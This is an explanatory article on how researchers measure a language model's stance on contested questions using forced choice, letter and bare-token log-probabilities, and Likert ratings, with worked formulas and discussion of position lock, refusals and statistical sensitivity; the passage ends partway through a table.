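# Measuring a language model's stance: forced choice, letter log-probabilities, bare-token log-probabilities and Likert ratings

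## What are the four ways of measuring a language model's stance?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots built on these models answer questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. A model's *stance* is the side it takes on such a question and how strongly it takes it. To measure stance, researchers give the model an *item* (one question or statement) and convert its output into a *stance score*, a number above zero for support and below zero for opposition. The rule for this conversion is called the *read-out*.

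Researchers commonly measure a language model's stance in four ways. In a *forced choice*, the model must pick one of the listed options, and the researcher counts the picks. *Letter log-probabilities* use the same kind of prompt, but the researcher looks at the probability the model gave each option's letter. *Bare-token log-probabilities* use the probability of an answer word, such as Yes or No, instead of a letter. A *Likert rating* is a number or label on an ordered scale of agreement, such as 1 to 5.

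Some researchers measure stance to compare models. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that models often take opposing sides on the same political issue, and that some of these positions change under different prompts while others stay the same. Auditors want to know what a particular product tells the public. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) raises a difficulty for them, which is that a questionnaire makes a model pick an option even if it would tell a real user it has no opinions, and the pick is recorded as a preference.

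The most demanding use is to test whether *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, has changed a model's stance. The researcher scores the *starting model* (the model before fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model in the same way, then takes the difference. This is difficult because the difference may be small, and a bias in the read-out may have changed along with the stance. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on three datasets and then measured whether it preferred spreadsheet tasks or emotional-support tasks, using 400 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders.

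### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*Sampling* means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most probable token even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable token. If a model gives one answer 51% and the other 49%, it will return the first answer every time at temperature 0.

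A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is 0 for certainty and falls without limit as the probability shrinks. Subtracting the log-probability of one answer from that of its rival gives the *log-odds*:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

This number is also the difference between the two tokens' logits, as *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) explains. Its sign shows which token the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly. If we consider only the two answers, log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the first answer.

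| Log-odds (Yes over No) | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.998 |

Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 increases the probability by 23 percentage points, but raising them from 5 to 6 increases it by less than half a point. This effect is called *saturation*, and it means that when the probability is near 0 or 1, a substantial shift in log-odds barely changes it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in language models, reports its results in log-odds to avoid saturation, because the probability of "Acceptable" was under 0.1 in 59% of its examples.

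Log-odds don't show the *answer mass*, which is the total probability of the two answers. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same log-odds as 0.75 and 0.25, although in the first case the model would write something else 96% of the time. The answer mass can be much smaller than that. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests whether traits pass to a model through a judge's scores, an animal's name as the first word of an answer had a log-probability between −16 and −23 before training, which is at most about one chance in nine million. The log-odds between two such names can still be calculated.

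Answer mass tends to be a concern with a *base model*, which is trained only to continue text. Given a questionnaire, it may continue with another question instead of an answer. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) used models without this further training, so it scored the contents of the options instead of relying on the models to answer in a set format.

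### One item in four forms

Take the item "The voting age should be lowered to 16." As a forced choice it might read:

```
Do you agree or disagree with this statement?
"The voting age should be lowered to 16."
(A) Agree
(B) Disagree
You have to pick one option. Reply with A or B only.
```

The researcher samples a number of replies, half of them with Agree and Disagree in the other order. This swap is *counterbalancing*. If $n_+$ replies pick Agree and $n_-$ pick Disagree, then

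$$S_{\text{choice}} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Fourteen picks for Agree and six for Disagree give a score of 0.4. The formula leaves out refusals, so the researcher has to report them separately. A model in *position lock* returns the same letter whichever option that letter stands for, so it scores exactly 0 and looks neutral. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) takes its title from this problem.

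For letter log-probabilities the prompt stays the same and no reply is necessary. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, once in each order. Writing $p_1$ for the order with Agree behind A and $p_2$ for the order with Agree behind B:

$$S_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(B)} + \log\frac{p_2(B)}{p_2(A)}\right]$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.28 in the first order, and B 0.55 and A 0.44 in the second. The log-odds are 0.92 and 0.22, and the score is their mean, 0.57. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, read letter probabilities on 1,498 questions from American opinion polls.

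The bare-token form removes the lettered list:

```
Do you agree with this statement?
"The voting age should be lowered to 16."
Answer Yes or No.
```

A model can begin its answer with "Yes" or "yes", and these are different tokens, so the formula adds up the variants on each side:

$$S_{\text{bare}} = \log\big[p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{yes})\big] - \log\big[p(\text{No}) + p(\text{no})\big]$$

*Rule vs. Consequence* uses a formula of this kind. The words it counts include "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable", and it uses no option letters.

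"Bare-token" is a descriptive label, since the field has no settled term and the nearest established ones cover slightly different ground. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) contrasts "cloze prompting" with "multiple choice prompting"; *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) uses "string scoring" and "label scoring"; *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) uses "cloze" and "lettered". In cloze scoring, the prompt does not show the options, and an answer may have several tokens, whose log-probabilities the researcher adds together. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. A bare-token log-probability is the log-probability of one answer word as the next token, with no letter standing in for it. The instruction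 may name the answer words, as it does above, or leave them out.

The Likert form asks for a degree of agreement:

```
How far do you agree with this statement?
"The voting age should be lowered to 16."
1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither,
4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree
Reply with one number only.
```

The score places the mean rating $\bar r$ on a scale from −1 to 1, with the midpoint at zero:

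$$S_{\text{Likert}} = \frac{\bar r - 3}{2}$$

The mean rating can be calculated from sampled replies or from the probabilities of the five digits, rescaled to add up to 1. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 for the ratings 1 to 5, the mean is 3.35 and the score is 0.175. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used the digits' probabilities where they were available and drew ten samples at temperature 1 where the provider hid them. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used a seven-point scale, drew 30 samples per prompt at temperature 0.8, and converted each rating $d$ to a score with $(d-4)/3$.

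### Where the four differ

The read-outs differ in what the prompt displays, in which tokens count as answers, and in whether the researcher samples replies or reads probabilities.

| Read-out | Prompt displays | Tokens that count | Sampled or read | Range of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Options with letters | A, B | Sampled | −1 to 1 |
| Letter log-probability | Options with letters | A, B | Read | No limit |
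| Bare-token log-probability | Question without letters | Yes, No and their variants | Read | No limit |
| Likert rating | Numbered scale | 1 to 5 | Either | −1 to 1 |

These choices are largely independent. For example, a researcher could combine the bare-token prompt with the counting used in forced choice by sampling Yes and No replies and counting them. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) sorts eight methods of getting survey answers from models by features such as whether they need access to token probabilities and whether they restrict the vocabulary. It separately varies whether the options carry letters, and it finds no standard practice. Access often determines which method a researcher can use, because many providers return probabilities for only the top few tokens, or for none.

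Going from letter log-probabilities to a forced choice changes only the use of sampling. Going from a forced choice to bare-token log-probabilities changes all three, so a gap between those two scores has no single obvious cause. Changing several things at once can also reverse a result. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in the form of the question and in four other settings, and the two rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6). Their tests had right answers, which stance items lack, but the scores are calculated in much the same way.

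### Validity, reliability and sensitivity

*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the stance rather than something else, such as a tendency to choose the letter A. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) draws on a causal definition from psychology, which requires that the attribute exist in the system being tested and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. In practice, researchers look for indirect evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds, including whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and whether it predicts relevant behaviour.

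*Reliability* is the stability of a score when nothing relevant has changed. Lin distinguishes test-retest reliability, measured by repeating the same test, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by giving an equivalent version of it. Parallel-forms reliability is harder for language models to achieve. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had reported. A model at temperature 0 could have almost perfect test-retest reliability and still have poor parallel-forms reliability.

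*Sensitivity* is the smallest real change in stance that a measure can detect with a given amount of compute. If two models are each sampled 100 times and their picks are split almost evenly, chance alone can produce a difference of about 14 percentage points between them, so a shift in log-odds much below 0.6 is hard to tell from noise. Reading the probabilities removes this sampling error and makes far smaller shifts detectable, though these may not matter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, 24 experimental conditions reached statistical significance, but of those the study measured further, only 2 changed the choice the model made when sampled.

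For a test of fine-tuning, the quantity of interest is the change in one read-out's score:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{starting}}$$

Two measures show changes of *opposite sign* when $\Delta$ is positive for one and negative for the other, even if neither score crosses zero. For example, if the letter score on the voting age falls from 1.2 to 0.7 while the bare-token score rises from −0.9 to −0.3, the changes are −0.5 and +0.6. The letter score has moved against votes at 16, while the bare-token score has moved in favour. The sizes of $\Delta$ are hard to compare across measures with different scales, but the signs can be compared if each change is larger than its own noise.

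### Is there one stance to measure?

Lin's first condition, that the attribute exists, is disputed. Some researchers regard a language model as a store of many possible characters. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such account, in which the first phase of training teaches the model a range of personas and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Santurkar and colleagues went further. They did not credit models with opinions of their own, and held that a model reflects the opinions of the people who shaped it.

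By contrast, *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models have coherent preferences, which become more orderly as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this claim more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should pick a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. Even one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, so the result is better evidence that the preferences are disordered than that they don't exist.

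The evidence on political opinions is also mixed. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' answers changed with how the prompt forced a choice, and they recommended "local rather than global claims" about a model's views. But *MillStone* (2025) cites 2024 work in which large models judged a given topic consistently across paraphrases, languages and question types, at times more consistently than people. People's own answers can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that survey answers on several issues correlated only weakly from one interview to the next.

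The dispute matters most when two measures conflict. For example, fine-tuning may make a model more likely to answer Yes to a plain question about the voting age but less likely to pick Agree from a lettered list. If the model has one stance on the voting age, the two measures cannot both be right about it. But if it has stances only under particular conditions, both can be right, and the researcher has to ask which condition is closer to how people will use the model.

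## What does a forced choice measure, and when does it mislead?

In a forced choice on the voting-age item, a researcher might draw 40 replies, 20 in each order of the options. If $a_1$ is the share of Agree picks when Agree is option A and $a_2$ the share when it is option B, the stance score can be written as

$$S_{\text{choice}} = a_1 + a_2 - 1$$

Each draw starts a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and the temperature has to be above 0.

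Forced choice needs only the text of the reply, so it works on closed models whose token probabilities outsiders can't see. A short program can score a single letter, so no second model has to judge what the reply meant. It also limits evasion, which is a problem with some models. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, a simulated user pressed 13 assistants for their opinions over five turns, and Llama 4 Maverick refused to engage in 29.8% of its conversations.

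### Forcing answers to the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and ten of those studies used prompts that pushed the model to pick an answer. They then gave the test to ten models from 2023 at temperature 0, at first without pushing them to pick an answer.

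Most of the models often failed to give a usable answer. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave one, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave the most, answering 75.8% of the propositions usably. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the unusable replies. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were plain refusals. Another 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one side, so a program that only counts letters would discard some replies that favoured a side.

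Next the team tried four ways of forcing an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers. The GPT-3.5 models answered at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt contained threats. A comparison that uses one forcing prompt therefore leaves out some models, and which ones it leaves out depends on the prompt.

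Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. The team tried ten versions of the prompt, asking for the model's "view" or "thoughts" instead of its "opinion". Across these versions, Mistral both agreed and disagreed with 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 with 23. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020.

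Finally, the researchers asked these two models to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear side. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched the other way on any. Since both versions demanded a side, that demand alone can't explain the reversals. The models may have tended to agree with any statement that came with a list of options, or to argue against things when writing, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

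These models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Later researchers have often dropped the list of options. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) took 19 economic propositions from the same test, let 12 models answer freely, and then repeated each proposition with an argument for or against it. About 52% of the left-leaning models' stances reversed when an argument was added. The scoring allowed only agreement or disagreement, so it still forced a side on any reply that argued both, even though the prompts were open-ended.

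### Position lock

Counterbalancing gives a model in position lock a score of 0, the same as a model with no preference. A weaker pull towards one letter can distort the score as well. These four imaginary models each answer the voting-age item 40 times:

| Model | Agree picks when Agree is A | Agree picks when Agree is B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports votes at 16 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.7 |
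| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| Always answers A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Supports, but drawn to A | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.3 |

If fine-tuning turned the model in the first row into the one in the fourth, the score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. That would look like a loss of support, but the model might only have developed a stronger bias toward the letter A.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* looked for position lock in nine models from five companies. It used 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as consistency against mercy or confidentiality against care. The prompts were in Korean, and each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. The study summarised the answers with an *extremity index*, which is the average size of a model's stance scores, ignoring their signs:

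$$E = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} |S_i|$$

The index is 1 if the model picked the same option every time on every dilemma, and 0 if its picks split evenly on all of them.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered B in 95% of draws, and its majority letter was the same in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. Its index was 0.06, which could be mistaken for almost perfect neutrality. Claude Opus 4.8, with an index of 0.34, kept the same majority letter in both orders on 11 dilemmas, and on one of those it answered B in all 40 draws. GPT-5.5, with an index of 0.95, did not keep the same majority letter on any dilemma.

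Across the nine models, the index and the fraction of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986. According to the study, this correlation is largely structural, because a locked dilemma scores near 0 and adds almost nothing to the index. A model locked on 61% of the dilemmas therefore can't have an index much above 0.39. Better evidence comes from putting the same questions to the same models by other routes. The researchers first reached Opus and Claude Sonnet 5 through Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek through a general-purpose agent program that left it little room to reason. They then called the models directly through each provider's API, and finally switched reasoning on.

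| Model and measure | Original program | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, locked fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, extremity index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5, locked fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5, extremity index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, locked fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extremity index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

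(DeepSeek returned empty replies through the API without reasoning, so it has no middle value.)

An auditor using the first route would have called Opus 4.8 soft, and one using the second would have called it fairly decided. Its index rose between the first two columns, and reasoning was off in both, so reasoning can't have caused the rise. Something in the command-line program probably did. When the researchers added a typical agent's system prompt to the API, Opus's shares moved by 0.17 on average, but not towards the command-line program's results. The researchers claim only that the low readings weren't measuring stance, not that the reasoning column shows the model's true stance.

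A locked dilemma can also occur by chance. With 20 draws in each order, a model that picks at random has a majority for A with probability 0.412, a majority for B with the same probability, and a tie otherwise. The chance that both orders have the same majority letter is

$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.339$$

or about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are well above this floor, but Sonnet's 9 are not, and the study counts Sonnet as undecided. The same floor applies to the other columns. Opus's 0.39 through the API is 7 dilemmas, which is no longer clear evidence of a lock.

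Position lock may also affect the results of studies that didn't test for it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose between two options, such as a male and a female job candidate, presented in both orders. The preferences were much stronger when the models reasoned first. On one set of stereotypes, a 120-billion-parameter model had a preference gap of 0.65 with reasoning and 0.00 without it. The researchers concluded that reasoning amplifies bias, but they averaged over the two orders, so position lock in the answers without reasoning would produce the same pattern.

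Newer models aren't necessarily affected. Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas when asked in English, at every level of reasoning effort tested. A score far from zero is also fairly safe, because a lock pulls scores towards zero. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 were clearly on opposite sides of ten dilemmas, which a lock could not have caused. A score that is near zero or shrinking needs checking. The raw letters are enough for a first check. The letters' probabilities allow a finer one, because the researcher can use them to split the log-odds into a part that follows the content and a part that follows the letter.

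### Refusals and answers that a program can't read

A model doesn't always answer with a letter, even under a strict instruction to do so. Through the API, Opus 4.8 refused in 74 of 720 draws (10.3%), on the grounds that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused through the command-line program. In the test with an agent's system prompt, refusals fell from 85 in 720 to none. Whether a model answers a forced choice can therefore depend on instructions that the researcher didn't write and may not be able to see.

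Researchers usually drop refusals and calculate the share from the remaining picks, as *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* did. The share is biased unless the model would have split its refused draws in the same way as the others, and fine-tuning can change that bias. Suppose that on the voting-age item the starting model picks Agree 18 times and Disagree 6 times, and refuses 16 times. After fine-tuning it no longer refuses, and picks Agree 24 times and Disagree 16 times. With refusals dropped, the score (the Agree share minus the Disagree share) falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although the model now picks Agree more often.

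A researcher can show how much the refusals matter by counting them all for one side and then all for the other. The starting model's score could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, too wide a range to support a claim that it fell to 0.2. The two orders also need to be averaged separately before they are combined. If a model always answers A but refuses half the time when Agree is labelled B, pooling the draws gives 20 Agree picks out of 30 answers and a false score of 0.33, while taking the mean of the two orders' averages gives 0.

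Some studies repeat a prompt when the model refuses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted prompts that led to a refusal or an unreadable rating up to five more times, and excluded a prompt only if all six attempts failed. If the attempts are independent, a model that refuses a prompt half the time has only a 1 in 64 chance of refusing six times in a row. Its refusals therefore almost disappear from the final data, so it helps that the study took its refusal rates from the first attempt. Retrying adds data but doesn't remove the bias that comes from dropping refusals, because under the same assumption the extra answers to a prompt will on average split between Agree and Disagree in the same proportion as the first ones.

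Another solution is to make refusal one of the options. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, add "Refused" to every question's options. Their index of how strongly a model takes sides counts a refusal as neutral, which is simple but makes a model that often refuses look moderate. Their index of reliability treats a refusal as a separate kind of answer, equally far from agreement and disagreement.

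Marcuzzi and colleagues tested how letting a model decline affects its remaining picks. They added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option and compared the preference gap with and without it. On the stereotype set mentioned above, models took the new option in fewer than 20% of draws, and the gap never moved by more than 6 percentage points. On BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about social groups, they took it in 80% to 99.7% of draws, and the gap moved by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models. For one model it fell from 34.2% to 5.4%. The researchers describe the effect of the neutral option as marginal, which fits the first set but not the second. When a model declines most of the time, its few remaining picks are a poor guide to what it would pick if it had to choose. These data concern social bias, but there is no obvious reason why political items would be less affected.

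A program that extracts answers too loosely can also record choices the model never made. In an early version of the analysis in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, the program accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined one dilemma in 26 of 40 draws with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The program counted each of these refusals as an answer, which made the dilemma look locked. The team fixed the error by requiring the reply to begin with the letter, and could find it only because they had kept the raw text.

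### Does forcing reveal a leaning or create one?

Defenders of forced choice argue that a model's neutrality may be superficial. If a model leans towards votes at 16 but answers every direct question with "there are arguments on both sides", an unforced test will miss the leaning, which could still affect the model's essays or advice. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a false claim of neutrality that only a forced choice could reveal. Their models sometimes claimed to be choosing at random, but on the stereotype set, 59% to 82% of these choices favoured the same content after the options were swapped. Real randomness would give 50%, and position lock 0%.

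In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political, to the base model and to the version trained as an assistant. The assistant wrote balanced text on every political prompt, and its activations covered less than a quarter of the base model's range along this direction. But the direction still existed, and artificially strengthening it could bring partisan text back.

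This shows that a model can give neutral output while its activations have partisan structure, but not that a questionnaire measures that structure. The assistant's activations were almost all on the Republican side, whereas forced-choice studies usually place chat models on the left. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in those studies may come from the format. When a model has to choose an answer, its default picks may happen to match the answers that a particular test counts as progressive.

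The objection that a forced choice records a preference the model would never show a user applies more to some models than to others. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. On 77 of them, at least half of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent, so a forced choice there would attribute to GPT a leaning its users seldom see. On 50 issues, at least half of Grok's responses argued only in favour, so Grok often takes a side without being forced. No model refused most of the time on any issue. Users may also bring out leanings that no questionnaire would predict. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, when the simulated user argued a case instead of asking for an opinion, the median model took the user's side on 79% of topics, whichever side that was.

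If forcing reveals real leanings, forced picks should help predict what a model does elsewhere. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this in *Mind the Gap*. They had 24 models compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They then compared the ranking with the models' picks in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Leaving those comparisons out made the ranking a better predictor of the picks, so the answers that forcing had added were mostly noise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

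But the dilemmas in that comparison were also forced choices. When the models could stay neutral on the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to about zero or below, because too few picks remained to rank the values. The result therefore supports the objection on items where the model has no clear preference, and the defence on items where it has one. Researchers can find out which kind an item is by asking it with and without a neutral option.

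In a test of fine-tuning, the starting model and the fine-tuned model are under the same pressure to pick an answer. If their picks differ, training changed something, provided that position lock and refusals have stayed the same. This doesn't show that users will notice a difference. If a model's Agree picks on the voting age rise from 30% to 60% but it still sets out both sides when it can answer freely, training has changed what it picks when forced, but apparently not what it tells users.

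## What does reading the letters' probabilities add to counting choices?

A forced choice records which letter the model picked, but not how probable the other letter was. If a model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.28, twenty draws could easily contain anywhere from 10 to 18 As. Reading the probabilities removes this uncertainty and lets the researcher separate the model's leaning from its bias towards a letter. But these probabilities cover only the first token of the reply, and the rest may point to a different answer.

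### How the score is calculated

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the procedure of Santurkar and colleagues as the de facto standard for surveying language models. It has four steps:

1. Write the question as a multiple-choice prompt that stops where the answer letter should come.
2. Run the model once and note the log-probability of each option's letter as the next token, ignoring all other tokens.
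3. Exponentiate each log-probability to turn it back into a probability.
4. Divide each probability by the sum for all the letters, so that they add up to 1.

Many of the poll questions had "Refused" as their last option. Santurkar and colleagues left its letter out of the fourth step and calculated the probability of refusal separately, as that letter's share of the total probability of all the letters.

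On the voting-age item, dividing the probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.28 for B by their sum gives 0.714 and 0.286. With two options, this rescaling doesn't change the log-odds, because the sum cancels out.

It is easy to read the wrong token's probability in the second step, because a model's vocabulary may have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization for Multiple-Choice Question Answering with LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of handling that space, which lead the researcher to read the probabilities of different tokens.

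When Santurkar and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21 Labs for only the top 10. By 2025, OpenAI returned 20, according to Ahnert and colleagues. If a letter was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the highest probability it could have had, which is either the lowest probability on the list or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever is smaller.

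Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.98, A has 0.90, the least likely listed token has 0.004, and B isn't listed. B then gets 0.004, and the log-odds of A over B are 5.4. The true log-odds could be far higher, so fine-tuning could lower B's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million without changing the score. If both letters are missing, they get the same value, and the score is 0 whichever one the model favors.

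### How much smaller a change can it detect?

Reading the letters' probabilities is more sensitive than counting choices because of how probability depends on log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of Agree and $x$ is its log-odds, the slope of $p$ against $x$ is $p(1-p)$. A small shift $d$ in log-odds therefore changes the share of Agree picks by about $d\,p(1-p)$.

A researcher who samples $n$ replies from each of two models gets a difference between the shares with a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Setting the two equal gives the number of draws:

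$$d\,p(1-p) = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{15.7}{p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

| Share of Agree picks | Draws per model for $d$ = 0.5 | For $d$ = 0.2 | For $d$ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1,570 | 12,800 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 4,400 | 35,600 |
| 0.99 | 6,300 | 39,600 | 323,600 |

Reading the probability takes one pass of the model per prompt, or two to cover both orders of the options, wherever $p$ lies.

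The bottom row matters in practice because instruction-tuned models often have extreme probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had models answer opinion questions in the role of a described person. On more than half the items, the models gave the same answer every time they were given the same role and question, and their internal probabilities were concentrated on one option. In every family they could compare, this was more pronounced in the instruction-tuned model than in its base model. Counting picks on such items would miss all but very large shifts.

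A log-odds shift of 0.07 changes only about 7 replies in 10,000 at $p = 0.99$ and fewer than 2 in 100 at $p = 0.5$.

Reading probabilities does nothing about variation between items. Fine-tuning may raise the score on the voting age, lower it on compulsory voting and leave it unchanged on postal votes. If the changes on $k$ items have a standard deviation of $s$, the average change has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, however exactly the researcher knows each one. The number of items needed to detect an average shift of $d$ is

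$$k \approx \frac{7.85\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.07$, that is about 400 items. The same problem arises with wordings in a study of one item, because a shift measured on one phrasing of the voting-age question may not appear on another.

### Separating the leaning from the bias

Let $d_1$ be the log-odds of A over B when Agree is option A, and $d_2$ the log-odds of A over B when Agree is option B. Assume that each consists of a leaning towards Agree, $c$, and a bias towards A, $b$. The leaning favours A in the first order and B in the second:

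$$d_1 = b + c, \qquad d_2 = b - c$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$c = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

The content part, $c$, equals the counterbalanced letter score. In the earlier voting-age example, $d_1$ is 0.92 and $d_2$ is −0.22, which gives the same leaning of 0.57 towards Agree and a bias of 0.35 towards A.

This split can tell a loss of support from a growing bias towards A, which a forced choice can confuse. Suppose a model picks Agree 90% of the time when it is option A and 80% when it is option B, and that after fine-tuning these figures are 99% and 30%:

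| | Forced-choice score | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Content $c$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 2.20 | −1.39 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.29 | 4.60 | 0.85 | 1.87 | 2.72 |

The forced-choice score falls by more than half, but almost all of the change is in the bias rather than the content part. Counts work poorly for this calculation because 20 picks of A in 20 draws would give infinite log-odds.

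The split depends on the assumption that leaning and bias add together. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption in a more general form. It treats the probability of a letter as proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option behind it, and it assumes that reordering the options changes neither. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Two orders give two measurements for two unknowns, so the data will always fit and can't show whether the assumption is wrong. A large $b$ is therefore a reason for caution about $c$, since a small error in the assumption could outweigh the leaning.

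Nor does $b$ show what kind of bias it is. In both orders A comes first, so a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first option have the same effect. Separating them takes a further swap, in which the option labelled B comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used all four arrangements in one of their experiments. If $\ell$ is the bias towards the letter A and $q$ the bias towards the first position, the log-odds of Agree over Disagree in each arrangement are as follows, with invented values in the last column:

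| Options as listed | Log-odds of Agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | $c + \ell + q$ | 0.92 |
| A. Disagree, B. Agree | $c - \ell - q$ | 0.22 |
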